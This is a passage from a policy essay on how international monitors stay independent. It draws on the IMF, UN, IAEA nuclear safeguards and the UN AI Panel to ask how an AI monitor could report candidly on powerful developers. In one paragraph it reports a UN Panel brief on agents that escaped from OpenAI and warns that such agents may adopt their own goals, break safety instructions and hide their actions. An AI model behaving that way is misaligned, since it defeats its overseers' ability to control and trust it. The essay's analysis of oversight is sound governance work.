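The IMF's Executive Board can appoint a managing director by a majority of the votes, for renewable five-year terms. Since the 1940s governments have followed an informal bargain under which a European runs the IMF and an American runs the World Bank, and all 12 managing directors have been European. Europe doesn't fully control the choice, though. In 2000 the United States rejected Germany's first nominee, Caio Koch-Weser, and Germany had to propose somebody else. Kristalina Georgieva, the present head, was the only nominee in both 2019 and 2024.

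A head chosen this way owes the job to a few governments and needs their support for a second term. Those governments also help decide what happens if the head is accused of misconduct. In 2021 lawyers hired by the World Bank reported that Georgieva, in her previous job there, had pressed staff to improve China's rating in a flagship publication. She denied it. The IMF's Board questioned her and the lawyers, then declared its confidence in her. She received the hearing that Bustani was denied, but the Board represented the IMF's shareholders, including the governments that had chosen her.

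Other bodies let a single state block an appointment. In 1996 the United States vetoed a second term for the UN Secretary-General, Boutros Boutros-Ghali, although the other 14 members of the Security Council supported him. The WTO appoints its head by consensus, and American opposition held up Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala's appointment until after the US election of November 2020, according to Third World Network.

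A head who serves a single, longer term doesn't need to please anyone to be reappointed. The best test comes from the European Court of Human Rights, where judges served renewable six-year terms until 2010 and now serve a single nine-year term. The political scientist Øyvind Stiansen compared judges' behaviour before and after the change and found that it made them more independent of their home governments. The head of a monitoring body is in a similar position, although judges share the blame for an unwelcome ruling with their colleagues.

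A head limited to a single term may still want a different job. In 2026 Grossi ran for UN Secretary-General while still in charge of the IAEA. Any of the Security Council's five permanent members can veto a candidate, and his agency reports on matters that all five care about, especially Iran. No public evidence suggests that he changed a finding, but outsiders shouldn't have to wonder whether he did. A monitor could bar its head from seeking any post its members can award until a year or two after leaving.

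Governments can also punish people without removing them. Judges at the International Criminal Court serve nine years and can't be re-elected, yet in 2025 the United States imposed financial sanctions on several of them over cases concerning American and Israeli conduct. One, the French judge Nicolas Guillou, said he had lost the use of bank cards and accounts with American companies. An AI specialist who lost access to American cloud computing and software could hardly work. Countries that host or support a monitor could promise its staff banking and legal help in advance, but none has yet shown it can fully shield someone from American sanctions.

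### Staff on loan

The treaty that created the OPCW forbids its head and staff to "seek or receive instructions from any Government". The UN Charter has a similar clause, and the IMF's founding treaty requires staff to owe their duty entirely to the IMF. These clauses have some legal force. The ILO Tribunal cited the OPCW clause as evidence that Bustani was an international civil servant entitled to the Tribunal's protection. But the clauses do little to prevent self-censorship, because staff can censor themselves without being instructed to. The IMF economists who felt "owned" by governments before 2008 worked under the IMF's clause.

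The clause has also not always protected staff from a determined home state. In 1952 and 1953 the UN dismissed American employees who had refused to answer a US Senate subcommittee's questions about communist ties. The UN's own tribunal ruled for 11 of them and ordered the organisation to take four back. The Secretary-General refused and paid the four more compensation instead, much as the OPCW paid Bustani half a century later.

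Large contributors also expect their nationals to hold certain posts. At the UN, French officials have long run peacekeeping, British officials humanitarian affairs, American officials political affairs and Chinese officials economic and social affairs. At the IMF, the post of first deputy managing director customarily goes to an American. Dan Katz took it in October 2025, coming directly from the US Treasury, where he had been chief of staff. When IMF staff assessed the American economy a few months later, the IMF still published harsh findings on US debt and tariffs.

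At the IAEA, an American has usually run the management department and a Russian the nuclear energy department, but the heads of safeguards, its most sensitive work, have come from countries such as Switzerland, Canada, Belgium, Finland and Italy. This is only a habit, and nobody has measured its effect. An AI monitor could easily copy it by giving senior posts in training or administration to nationals of the two states with the most AI work to monitor, and choosing someone from another country to run inspections.

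Secondment, in which a government lends an official and later takes them back, creates a more direct tie. The IAEA also uses "cost-free experts", specialists whose governments pay for them to work at the agency. They bring skills, such as sample analysis and satellite imagery, that its regular budget can't cover. But their next job, and often their present salary, comes from a government that the agency assesses.

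In 1983, Vladimir Yakimetz, a Soviet official on loan to the UN, applied for asylum in the United States and resigned from Soviet service. His UN managers wanted to keep him, but the organisation let his contract lapse. The UN tribunal upheld the decision, and in 1987 the International Court of Justice declined to overturn the tribunal's ruling.

The strongest evidence for limits on secondment comes from Iraq. The UN Special Commission, which the Security Council set up in 1991 to disarm the country, had little money and borrowed most of its inspectors from governments that kept paying their salaries. In 1999 American newspapers reported that the United States had used the commission's work to eavesdrop on Iraqi military communications. The commission never recovered its credibility, and when the Council created a successor that December, the Council required the staff to be international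 civil servants and paid for them out of Iraq's oil revenue.

In February 2003, weeks before the American invasion, the new body's head, Hans Blix, told the Council that his inspectors had not found any banned weapons, only a few empty chemical munitions. He did so against the wishes of the Council's most powerful member. The staffing rule was not the only reason he could, because the Council had changed the funding at the same time and Blix was stubborn. But if his inspectors had depended on Washington and London for their pay, they would have had more to lose by finding no banned weapons.

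Such a rule would be expensive for an AI monitor. Frontier developers pay leading researchers far more than any international civil service can, so the monitor would be tempted to borrow people from companies as well as governments. People it hired outright would know that their best-paid jobs afterwards would be at the firms they had inspected. Jess Cornaggia, Kimberly Cornaggia and Han Xia found that credit analysts at rating agencies inflated the ratings of companies that later hired them.

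A cooling-off period is meant to address this problem by barring former staff, for a year or more, from working for those they assessed. The evidence that the problem does harm is stronger than the evidence that cooling-off periods reduce it. A long ban would also put off good candidates. The monitor could pay people for the months in which they can't work, since the expense would be smaller than the harm from a bad inspection.

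### The UN Panel's experts and their employers

The UN's AI Panel has 40 members, who keep their ordinary jobs but are supposed to set aside their employers' interests. It has no inspectors to protect. Guterres promised in *Secretary-General's Press Conference on the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence* that the members would be "independent of any government, company, or institution".

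Four of the panel's 40 members have their main posts at large American technology firms, as Oweke pointed out. The UN's *Panel Members* lists Girmaw Abebe Tadesse, who leads a Microsoft laboratory in Kenya; Joëlle Barral, who leads research at Google DeepMind; Maximilian Nickel, a research director at Meta; and Silvio Savarese, chief scientist at Salesforce. No member works mainly for OpenAI or Anthropic, but Microsoft owns a large stake in OpenAI, as Google does in Anthropic.

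The figure of four does not count ties to states. Andrei Neznamov is a managing director at Sberbank, a state-controlled Russian bank that builds its own AI models. Yutaka Matsuo chairs the Japanese government's expert committee on AI strategy, and Japan is one of the Panel's donors. According to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*, the General Assembly appointed the members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. Ukraine abstained and raised a possible conflict of interest over an expert nominated by Russia.

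The limit of two members per country is based on nationality, so it also allows many members to live in the same country. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute counted nine members based in the United States and only three in Africa, although eight are African by nationality. Members who work at American universities need American grants and often American visas.

Ahmed went further in September 2026, alleging that the Panel had "close ties to donors who financed the AI giants". One such link is public. LawZero, the nonprofit laboratory that co-chair Yoshua Bengio founded in 2025, started with about $30 million from donors including the Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio launches nonprofit LawZero AI lab* (2025). Tallinn led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021. He has also warned about the dangers of AI for years, so a member writing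 to please him could as easily overstate the risks as go easy on AI firms, and either would make the Panel less candid.

Bengio also holds several connected public roles, as Kahl (2026) describes in *One Expert, Many Seats*. He chaired the International AI Safety Report for the British government and sits on the advisory board of a British research-funding programme. The programme awarded LawZero up to £697,756 for a project he leads. The government told the House of Lords that the board plays no part in choosing grants, but it did not answer a question about members' declarations and recusals. Kahl alleges no wrongdoing, but objects that each institution checks its own decision and none has shown that it checked how the roles combine.

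It would be hard to find 40 leading AI experts without conflicts of interest, so the UN's admission of conflicts is not damaging in itself. Kahl reports that the UN assessed members' declarations of interest before nominating them and agreed on safeguards where necessary, including recusal. But the public can't see the declarations or learn who has been recused from what. Tucker and colleagues found no declarations in the Panel's first report.

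| Body | What outsiders can see | What happens when an expert has a conflict |
|---|---|---|
| European Medicines Agency | Each expert's declaration, in a searchable database | The agency restricts or excludes the expert, depending on the interest |
| World Health Organization | Experts' relevant interests, around meetings and in reports | Officials may limit the expert's role |
| IPCC | Little about individuals, whose forms are confidential | A standing committee reviews the case; an expert with a unique contribution may stay if the IPCC explains why |
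| UN AI Panel | Members' jobs, but not their declarations | Recusal where agreed, without public notice |

The WHO damaged its credibility in 2009 by declaring an influenza pandemic without naming the experts who advised it. Journalists found in 2010 that some people who wrote its earlier pandemic guidance had received money from drug companies that profited from stockpiling. By the time an outside review found no sign that commercial interests had influenced the declaration, many people had already made up their minds. The review also criticised the WHO for not disclosing more.

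Publication alone does not solve the problem. The European Medicines Agency has the most open system of the four, yet in March 2024 the EU's highest court overturned the refusal of a drug for alcohol dependence because one of the experts consulted had worked on a rival product. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties' *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* warns that AI companies will bring similar challenges. This is a good reason for an AI monitor to have strict conflict-of-interest rules, since a developer that can't dispute a finding could attack the people who made it. The InterAcademy Partnership's *IAP Policy on Conflicts of Interest* likewise says that allegations of bias can undermine a scientific panel's report, however competent its authors are.

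### Whether to exclude industry experts

Many of the people who understand frontier models best work for the companies that build them. Morse, Trager and Lall (2025), in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, accept that industry has unparalleled information but would still bar current employees of companies and governments from the main expert committee. Former employees could join. Industry would have its own advisory council, which would meet the committee at least three times a year. It would also have up to three seats in each working group of 15 to 20 experts.

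The EU chose a similar rule for the scientific panel that advises its AI regulators. Members cannot be employed by, or under contract to, a provider of AI systems at any time during their term. The rule has not kept out everyone with deep technical knowledge, since Bengio is a member. But it still admits researchers whose universities depend on company grants or computing power, and the Irish campaigners think companies have already captured much of academia.

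A panel that includes company scientists can still publish a stark report. The IPCC did so in 2018 with its report on 1.5°C of warming, which had two lead authors from ExxonMobil and Saudi Aramco among about 90 authors and editors. But the UN Panel's four in 40 is a much larger share, and the IPCC could draw on thousands of published, independent papers, whereas much of the evidence about frontier models comes from the developers.

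Industry members' special knowledge is also of limited use to the UN Panel, because the Panel may only synthesise existing research and its company members presumably can't share their employers' secrets. They can help judge which published results to trust, but that is where their employers' interests matter most. An inspectorate could separate supplying information from judging it more clearly. In the invented case, the developer's engineers should explain why the chips ran for 35 days but have no part in deciding how much of that time to discount.

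The Panel's September brief on OpenAI's escaped agents is the best test so far of whether members who work for companies make the Panel timid. One member works for a major shareholder in OpenAI, but the brief was still critical. According to the UN's announcement, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the Panel concluded that basic cybersecurity practices had been overlooked and warned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do.

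But Google and Meta compete with OpenAI, and the incident was already public. A brief on an incident at Google or Meta, with their employees either present or publicly recused, would be a harder test of the Panel. Executives also have another route to the UN. Common Dreams reports that Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, co-chairs a new AI commission convened by the UN and its telecommunications agency, and that its members include the head of Amazon and a co-founder of Anthropic.

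## What nuclear inspectors may see in powerful states

A government can keep out even a monitoring body's well-chosen inspectors. Nuclear safeguards agreements allow a state to object to individual inspectors, and in September 2023 Iran used this right to exclude about a third of the IAEA's core group of experienced inspectors there. The agency's Director General, Rafael Grossi, protested but could not overrule Iran. The United States, Russia, China, Britain and France, which the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states, have a much stronger protection, because they decide which of their facilities the agency may inspect.

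### From declaration to conclusion

Every other member of the treaty must accept a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which covers all nuclear material in peaceful use on its territory. The government first declares what material it has and where, along with the design of each facility that handles the material. Inspectors study the designs to find the points where someone could remove material, and install cameras and seals there.

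The operators then keep accounts, and the government reports them to the agency. About once a year each operator closes the books and counts the stock. The "material unaccounted for" is the opening stock plus receipts, minus shipments, minus the stock found. A fuel factory that starts with 500 kg of uranium, receives 300 kg and ships 280 kg should have 520 kg left. If it finds 517 kg, 3 kg is unaccounted for. Small gaps are normal because scales are imprecise and dust settles in pipes, so analysts compare the gap with the error they expect from the instruments.

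Inspectors visit the factory to compare the accounts with shipping documents, count the containers, examine the seals and measure a random sample. In Vienna, analysts compare the results with trade data, satellite images and published research. They look for signs that somebody has diverted declared material, misused a declared plant or hidden material elsewhere. The secretariat then reports its conclusion about the state for that year to the Board of Governors.

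### Quantities and samples

Numerical rules make it hard for staff to go easy on a favoured state. The agency defines a "significant quantity" as roughly the amount of material from which a state could make one bomb, which is 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections* reported that Iran's 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60% was enough for ten weapons by this measure, if enriched further. That stock contained about 265 kg of uranium-235, a little over ten times the 25 kg threshold.

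The significant quantity also determines how many containers inspectors should check. Suppose a store holds 200 drums, each with 2.5 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. To divert 25 kg, the operator would have to empty 10 drums and falsify their labels. If inspectors open n of the N drums at random, any one falsified drum escapes with a probability of 1 − n/N. All d falsified drums escape with a probability of about (1 − n/N)^d. The agency decides what chance of missing them all it will accept, called β, and solves for n:

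n = N(1 − β^(1/d))

If 10 of 200 drums are falsified and the accepted miss rate is 10%, β^(1/d) is 0.1^(1/10), or 0.794. The sample is then 200 × 0.206, or about 41 drums. The formula is slightly approximate, and the exact chance of missing all 10 falsified drums with a sample of 41 is 9.5%.

An operator could instead take 125 g from every drum, which also adds up to 25 kg. With all 200 drums falsified, the formula gives a sample of only three, but the inspectors would need instruments precise enough to detect that a drum was 5% short. Inspectors therefore usually combine quick measurements of many containers with precise measurements of a few.

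The formula takes no account of whether the drums belong to an ally of the United States. To favour an ally, a team leader would have to record a smaller sample than the rule requires, and a reviewer could see that in the file. IMF economists who softened a sentence before 2008 left no such trace. But somebody still has to choose β, the accepted miss rate. If the agency set it at 50%, inspectors would open 13 drums instead of 41, so a monitor that wants to limit favouritism has to fix β as well as the formula.

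Numerical rules also work less well at very large plants. Japan's Rokkasho plant is designed to separate about 8,000 kg of plutonium a year from used fuel. A 1% measurement error would be 80 kg, or ten significant quantities, so the accounts alone could not show whether a bomb's worth was missing. Inspectors at such plants also rely on cameras, sensors and their own judgement.

### What the strongest states have agreed to

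At the end of June 2025, 191 states had safeguards agreements in force, according to the IAEA (2025). The agreements differ greatly in what they let inspectors see.

| Agreement | Who has one | What inspectors may check | Best conclusion the agency can draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive, with an Additional Protocol | Most states, including Germany and Japan | All nuclear material, with wider information and short-notice visits to look for hidden work | All nuclear material remained in peaceful activities |
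| Comprehensive only | Several dozen states | All nuclear material in law, but mostly declared sites in practice | Declared nuclear material remained in peaceful activities |
| Item-specific | India, Israel and Pakistan | Only the facilities, material and equipment that the agreement lists | The listed items remained in peaceful activities |
| Voluntary offer | The United States, Russia, China, Britain and France | Facilities that the agency selects from the state's own list | Material at the selected facilities remained in peaceful activities or left safeguards as the agreement allows |

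The Additional Protocol was a response to inspectors' failure to detect a large secret weapons programme in Iraq. They discovered the programme only after the 1991 Gulf War, though part of it was at a site where they had regularly checked other buildings. In 1997 the Board approved a model protocol that requires states to declare much more, including uranium mines and research that uses no nuclear material, and lets inspectors visit more places, often with a day's notice. States can decline to sign it, and Iran stopped applying its protocol in February 2021.

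The five nuclear-weapon states had no duty to accept inspections, but offered them partly to reassure countries such as West Germany and Japan, which feared that inspections would put their own nuclear industries at a commercial disadvantage. According to the IAEA's safeguards glossary, the agency's only general objective in these states is to detect material being withdrawn from safeguards at the selected facilities in ways the state's agreement with the agency doesn't allow. The United States has offered several hundred civilian facilities for inspection, and the agency inspects only a few of them at a time. When the United States accepted an Additional Protocol, it kept the right to refuse access to anything with direct national security significance.

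This light treatment makes sense because safeguards exist to detect a state secretly making its first bomb, and these five already have bombs. But they also owe more than half of the agency's regular budget, so the agency has almost never had to decide whether to report a serious breach by its most powerful funders. Before 2025 the Board had found six states in non-compliance (Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria), none of them a large contributor.

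Japan and Germany are partial exceptions, since both pay large shares of the agency's budget and accept full inspection. In January 2003 Japan acknowledged that 206 kg of plutonium, about 3% of all that its Tokai plant had separated since 1977, was unaccounted for. That was more than 25 significant quantities. Japan attributed the gap to plutonium lost in waste, radioactive decay and overestimates of what the used fuel had contained, and later reduced the unexplained amount to 59 kg. The agency said it had no evidence of diversion. The explanation was plausible and Japan had been open with inspectors for years, but a similar gap in a less trusted state would probably have caused more controversy.

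An AI monitor could not leave out the leading states. If it copied the nuclear powers' voluntary offers, Washington and Beijing would each list some data centres, and the monitor would report that nothing improper had happened at the ones it chose to inspect. The IAEA's successes therefore mostly show that an international body can be candid about states with little power over it.

### Rules or judgement for each state

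Until the early 2000s the agency planned its inspections mainly by type of facility. Inspectors gave a reactor in Canada about as much attention as a similar one anywhere else. This was evenhanded, but they spent much of their time in Canada, Germany and Japan, which had many facilities and little interest in building a bomb. They spent comparatively little time looking for secret sites.

The agency now writes a separate plan for each state, which it calls a state-level approach. Staff first work out the routes by which that state could obtain material for a weapon, such as diverting fuel from a declared plant or building a hidden one. They then set objectives for detecting each route and choose how often to inspect and what to measure. The IAEA's glossary lists six factors that staff may take into account:

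- the type of safeguards agreement and the conclusions the agency has drawn
- the state's nuclear industry and technical abilities
- the quality of its own accounting system
- the agency's ability to use certain measures there, such as unannounced inspections
- the state's cooperation with the agency
- the agency's past experience of inspecting it

From 2012 Russia and several other governments objected that this would politicize safeguards. They feared that the secretariat would rely on Western intelligence to treat states differently according to their relations with the West. The secretariat replied that the six factors were objective and that the list was complete. In 2014 it assured the Board that the approach created no new rights or duties.

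The objection has some force, because assessing a state's cooperation takes much more judgement than counting its reactors. A government that argues over every inspection may be hiding something or may merely distrust the inspectors. IMF and World Bank staff had similar discretion in their debt ratings and used it in ways that favoured countries friendly with their major shareholders. Researchers can't easily check safeguards for the same bias, because the plans for individual states are internal documents.

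But the old rules treated states equally only at the sites they had declared. Iraq had satisfied those rules while hiding most of its programme, so a return to uniform inspections would mainly help states with something to hide. An AI monitor would face the same choice, since a developer could run a forbidden experiment at an undeclared site. The monitor could reduce favouritism by setting a minimum number of inspections for everyone, using judgement only to add more, and recording the reason for each addition.

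### Contradicting the United States over Iraq

In its best-known display of candor, the IAEA contradicted its largest contributor, the United States. In early 2003 the US government was arguing that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme. It cited Iraq's attempts to buy high-strength aluminium tubes, which it believed were for uranium-enriching centrifuges, and reports that Iraq had sought uranium in Africa. On 7 March, less than two weeks before the invasion, ElBaradei told the Security Council what his inspectors had found. The agency published his statement as *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq*.

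By then, inspectors had carried out 218 inspections at 141 sites. Iraq said the tubes were for rockets, and its design documents, purchase records and committee minutes supported this. ElBaradei concluded that Iraq had probably not wanted the tubes for centrifuges and was highly unlikely to have managed the redesign needed to use them that way. None of the magnets Iraq had declared would work directly in a centrifuge bearing.

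The uranium reports rested on documents about a supposed sale by Niger. The agency's experts compared their format, contents and signatures with genuine letters from Niger's government and concluded that the documents were "not authentic", and outside specialists agreed. ElBaradei told the Council that these specific allegations were unfounded, and that three months of inspections had produced "no evidence or plausible indication" of a revived weapons programme.

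ElBaradei matched the strength of each claim to its evidence. He described the work on magnets as unfinished and promised to follow up any new information about uranium. The Independent reported more bluntly that the investigation had confirmed the tubes were unsuitable for centrifuges. ElBaradei's message was still clear despite his caution, because he stated his main conclusion plainly and attached his doubts to particular points.

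American intelligence officers privately accepted the finding on Niger. *Iraq's Reported Interest in Buying Uranium From Niger* (2003), which the CIA wrote four days after the speech, did not dispute that the documents were fakes. It added that the United States had given them to the IAEA in February, at the IAEA's request, with a warning about their reliability. Yet on 16 March Vice President Dick Cheney said on television that ElBaradei was "frankly" wrong about Iraq's nuclear programme. After the invasion, American investigators found no evidence of a concerted effort to restart the programme, which Iraq had ended in 1991.

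Backovsky and Bryson's *Going Nuclear?* attributes the agency's independence to a centralised organisation whose secretariat is insulated from politics. This is part of the explanation, since ElBaradei didn't need the Board's approval for what he said. But Bustani had similar formal protection at the OPCW, and the United States had removed him the year before.

ElBaradei had several other advantages. Security Council resolution 1441 gave inspectors the right to go anywhere in Iraq, and Iraq, under threat of invasion, supplied documents and allowed some private interviews. His staff had studied the country's nuclear work since 1991. The American claims were also specific enough to check, for example by comparing signatures. A claim that Iraq still hoped to build a bomb one day would have been much harder to refute. ElBaradei also had powerful supporters in France, Russia and China, which each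 had a veto in the Council and wanted the inspections to continue.

He was also reporting on Iraq, not the United States. Denying the Americans an argument took courage, and they later tried to stop his reappointment. But he didn't accuse them of breaking a rule, and he depended on Iraq, not Washington, for access to the evidence. An AI monitor that reported a breach by an American developer would have neither advantage.

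### South Korea and Iran

Scientists at a South Korean state research institute used lasers in 2000 to enrich about 0.2 g of uranium, some of it to 77%. Others had separated about 0.7 g of plutonium in 1982. The government disclosed the work while preparing its first declaration under the Additional Protocol. It had reportedly turned down earlier requests to visit the laser laboratory. The Board considered the case in 2004 and made no finding of non-compliance.

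Iran had hidden much more for much longer. In 2002 an Iranian opposition group exposed a large enrichment plant under construction at Natanz. Inspectors then learned that Iran had concealed nuclear work for 18 years, including importing uranium, testing centrifuges and separating a little plutonium. The Board declared Iran non-compliant in September 2005 and reported it to the Security Council in February 2006.

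On a favourable reading, the Board treated South Korea and Iran differently because their cases were different. South Korea's enriched uranium was less than a hundred-thousandth of a significant quantity, and the work had stopped. Iran was building a plant that could eventually supply material for bombs, and it changed its account several times as inspectors found new evidence. The Board also gave Iran more than two years to put things right while Britain, France and Germany negotiated with it.

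On a critical reading, the Board protected South Korea, an American ally. The Statute sets no minimum quantity for non-compliance, so the size of a breach should affect the Board's response but not whether it calls it a breach. Libya also admitted its secret programme and cooperated, but in 2004 the Board still found it non-compliant, reporting it to the Security Council for information only. Libya's programme was much larger than South Korea's, but the case showed that the Board could make the finding without seeking punishment. In 2005 the Board made no finding of non-compliance against Egypt, another partner of the United States, which had failed to report some nuclear experiments. Pierre Goldschmidt, who ran the agency's safeguards department at the time, later argued that the leniency towards South Korea and Egypt had set bad precedents.

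The difference in scale between Iran's and South Korea's undeclared nuclear work justifies sending only Iran to the Security Council, but not avoiding the word "non-compliance" for South Korea. South Korea's alliance with Washington is a plausible reason why few governments wanted to use the word.

Another test is coming in Australia, which plans to buy nuclear-powered submarines from the United States and Britain. A comprehensive agreement lets a state take nuclear material out of normal safeguards while the material powers a submarine, but only after the state and the agency agree on the arrangements. No country without nuclear weapons has done this. Hiroshima Prefecture (2026) reports in its annual review of nuclear policy that China wants all the agency's members to take part in the discussion. Australia insists that the agency may negotiate with it directly and in confidence. Egypt argues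 that the outcome will set a precedent and should therefore be open and free of discrimination.

China is not a neutral critic, because it competes with Australia's allies, but it is right that a confidential arrangement makes it harder to check whether the agency treats countries equally. Brazil is negotiating similar terms for its own nuclear-powered submarine, and the United States has approved South Korean plans to build such submarines. If the agency publishes the main terms for Australia, other governments can compare them with the terms it later accepts or refuses for other countries.

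### When a state refuses access

The IAEA's reports on Iran are a good model of how to write about evidence that inspectors could not obtain. The agency stopped its inspections when Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites nine days later. Iran then passed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. A partial agreement in September allowed inspectors to return gradually, but Iran cancelled it in November after the agency's Board demanded more information.

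IAEA staff separate what they know from what they don't in *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), Grossi's 4 June report to the Board. They estimate that Iran had 9,874.9 kg of enriched uranium on the day the attacks began. Of the 440.9 kg enriched up to 60%, they had verified 432.9 kg. They write that they cannot provide any information on the stockpile's "current size, composition or whereabouts". The summary lists five things they cannot verify, including whether Iran has stopped enriching uranium.

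The reports also identify who is responsible for each gap. They record that the agency withdrew its own inspectors for safety, and that American and Israeli attacks created an "unprecedented situation". But they also list 13 declared facilities that the 2025 attacks did not affect and that Iran still had to open to inspection. Iran had allowed inspectors into only the three units at the Bushehr power plant, and the report includes thanks for that access. These details show that the war explains some of the missing evidence and Iran's refusals explain more.

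The agency named the United States, its largest contributor, as an attacker, which a more timid secretariat might have avoided. It also recalled that its members had declared that armed attacks on peaceful nuclear facilities violate international law. Grossi repeated that nobody should ever attack such facilities, but the report draws no legal conclusion about the United States. The agency has no mandate to judge whether a war is lawful, though Iran could fairly point out that the agency listed Iran's own breaches in much more detail.

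A state that refuses access also loses its annual conclusion. In January 2026 the agency warned Iran that it could not conclude that no material had gone missing without declarations and visits. In a resolution of 10 June, also titled *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), the Board noted that the agency had drawn no conclusion for 2025 about previously declared material that it could not verify. No government had to vote for this penalty, which works because everyone expects a conclusion each year and notices when one is missing. An AI monitor could likewise publish a yearly conclusion on every large developer, which would make a refusal visible even if the inspectors had nothing else to report.

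The IAEA has spoken plainly about its lack of access, but the sites have not reopened to inspectors. Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025, for example, and inspectors planned to visit on the 13th, the day the bombing began. In November 2026 the agency told governments that it did not know the plant's exact location or whether it contained nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). In June the agency had called its lack of access "a matter of proliferation concern", and by November it had changed this to "serious proliferation concern".

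At the Board's meeting that month, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling", according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026). Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, replied that they were blaming the victim instead of the aggressor, the Iranian state outlet Press TV reported in *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026).

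The agency may even have lost access because of its candor. On 31 May 2025 it reported Iran's unresolved breaches and its growing stock of highly enriched uranium. The Board found Iran non-compliant on 12 June, and Israel attacked the next day. According to Hiroshima Prefecture, the United States later cited Grossi's figures to justify its own attack. Iranian officials accused Grossi of preparing the way for war. There is no evidence that a milder report would have prevented the attacks. But governments under inspection can see how others use a candid finding, and some may decide to reveal less.

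The agency's reports on Iran are better evidence of good drafting than of courage, because its largest funder, the United States, wanted them to be detailed. American diplomats told the Board in November 2025 that detailed technical reporting on Iran was "more important than ever" (United States, *U.S. Statement*, 2025). The agency has never had to write 10 pages about access that the United States itself refused.

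### Images, samples and borrowed intelligence

When inspectors can't enter a country, they can buy satellite images. In early 2026 the agency saw regular traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels, where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium, and asked for an immediate visit. It also identified damage at several sites without relying on Iran's account. But images can't show what a truck is carrying. They would help an AI monitor find large data centres, but not learn what the chips inside compute.

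Environmental samples provide more direct evidence. Inspectors wipe surfaces with cotton cloths, and laboratories look for particles of uranium or plutonium too small to see. The mix of isotopes shows how far someone enriched the uranium, and particles can remain for years after a clean-up. The agency sends the samples under code numbers to laboratories in several countries, so a technician who wanted to help or harm a particular state wouldn't know which samples to change. Inspectors still have to reach the surfaces, and the particles may have an innocent explanation, such as contamination on imported equipment.

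The agency has no spies, so it also depends on members for secret information, which has often been valuable. In April 2008 the United States showed that a Syrian building, which Israel had bombed the previous September, had probably been a nuclear reactor. Inspectors found uranium particles at the site that June, and in 2011 the agency concluded that it was very likely a reactor. After the Syrian government fell, the new authorities granted access again in June 2025, and samples from a related location also contained processed uranium.

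But the Americans had waited seven months, by which time Syria had cleared the ruins and put up a new building. Suppliers of intelligence can influence a monitor in this way without lying to it, because they choose when it learns something and which countries it learns about. The United States has good reason to share what it knows about Iran and little reason to share what it knows about Israel, which isn't a member of the treaty anyway. Even a monitor that checks every tip honestly would investigate its suppliers' enemies more thoroughly than their friends.

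Suppliers can also prevent the accused state from answering. From 2005 the agency received documents, mostly from Western governments, describing Iranian research on a nuclear warhead. Iran called them forgeries. ElBaradei complained that the suppliers would not let him give Iran copies, which made it harder to settle whether the documents were genuine.

In 2011 his successor, Yukiya Amano, published a long account of the warhead research, drawing on information from more than ten states and the agency's own work. By then a leaked American cable had quoted Amano assuring diplomats in 2009 that he was "solidly in the U.S. court" on Iran and other strategic questions. The cable made the report easier to dismiss, although it doesn't show that the report was wrong. In 2015, after further enquiries, Amano's staff concluded that Iran had run a coordinated weapons effort before the end of 2003.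 They found no credible evidence of such work after 2009. These findings were less alarming than some of the states that supplied information had wanted.

Inspectors also suffer from their association with intelligence services. In November 2026 Iran cited an American offer of rewards for nuclear information among its objections to inspections, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and European Powers Press Iran to Restore IAEA Site Access* (2026). Since the eavesdropping scandal in Iraq in the 1990s, a government can make this objection sound reasonable even when it is really trying to hide something.

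The Niger case shows how a monitor can use intelligence without letting the supplier decide the finding. The agency asked for the original documents, obtained genuine ones from another source to compare, and had outside experts check the comparison. An AI monitor would probably receive many American tips about Chinese laboratories and some Chinese tips about American ones. It could inspect on the basis of any tip but require its own evidence before reporting a breach. It could also publish how many tips it received about each country and how many it followed up, without naming the suppliers. Governments could then see whether it investigated its main informants as thoroughly as it investigated their rivals.

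## What AI developers let outside evaluators see and publish

When a state shuts out nuclear inspectors, they can still buy satellite images and ask other governments for intelligence. An AI evaluator that loses access has far fewer other sources of information. It can test models after their release, like anyone else, but unreleased models, training records and the staff who understand them are inside a few firms.

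Withholding access also attracts less attention than withholding money or votes. Missed payments and votes are recorded, but a developer that resents a report can answer the next request slowly or pick a different evaluator next time, and blame the schedule. Kalkar and colleagues write that frontier companies largely decide what evaluators assess, what becomes public and how to interpret the results. Some developers have reportedly given evaluators few details about a model and very little time to test it.

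METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models, is a good case for studying access because it depends little on developers for money. In August 2026 it reported about $71 million in new funding commitments over six months. Developers give it free use of their models, but Anthropic did not pay it for the assessment described below. Anthropic or OpenAI could still stop inviting METR to evaluate its models.

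### Invitation, contract and law

The UK's AI Security Institute relies on developers to share their models voluntarily, because it can't legally demand them. In 2025 Google told *Time* that it had given the institute Gemini 2.5 Pro only after releasing it to the public, too late for the institute's tests to influence the release.

A contract is more dependable because it fixes what the evaluator may see and publish, so the developer can't change the rules halfway through an awkward assessment. But the developer still chooses whom to sign with and whether to renew, and only a law can oblige it to admit an evaluator it doesn't want.

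Few laws require outside evaluation of AI developers. From January 2028, Illinois will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent audits and publish summaries, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). The developers will presumably choose and pay the auditors. California passed a law in September 2026 under which the state certifies evaluators, but Kalkar and colleagues note that no developer has to hire one. The FRONTIER AI Act, a bill in the US Congress, would require an assessment every six months by organisations that the Department of Commerce licenses.

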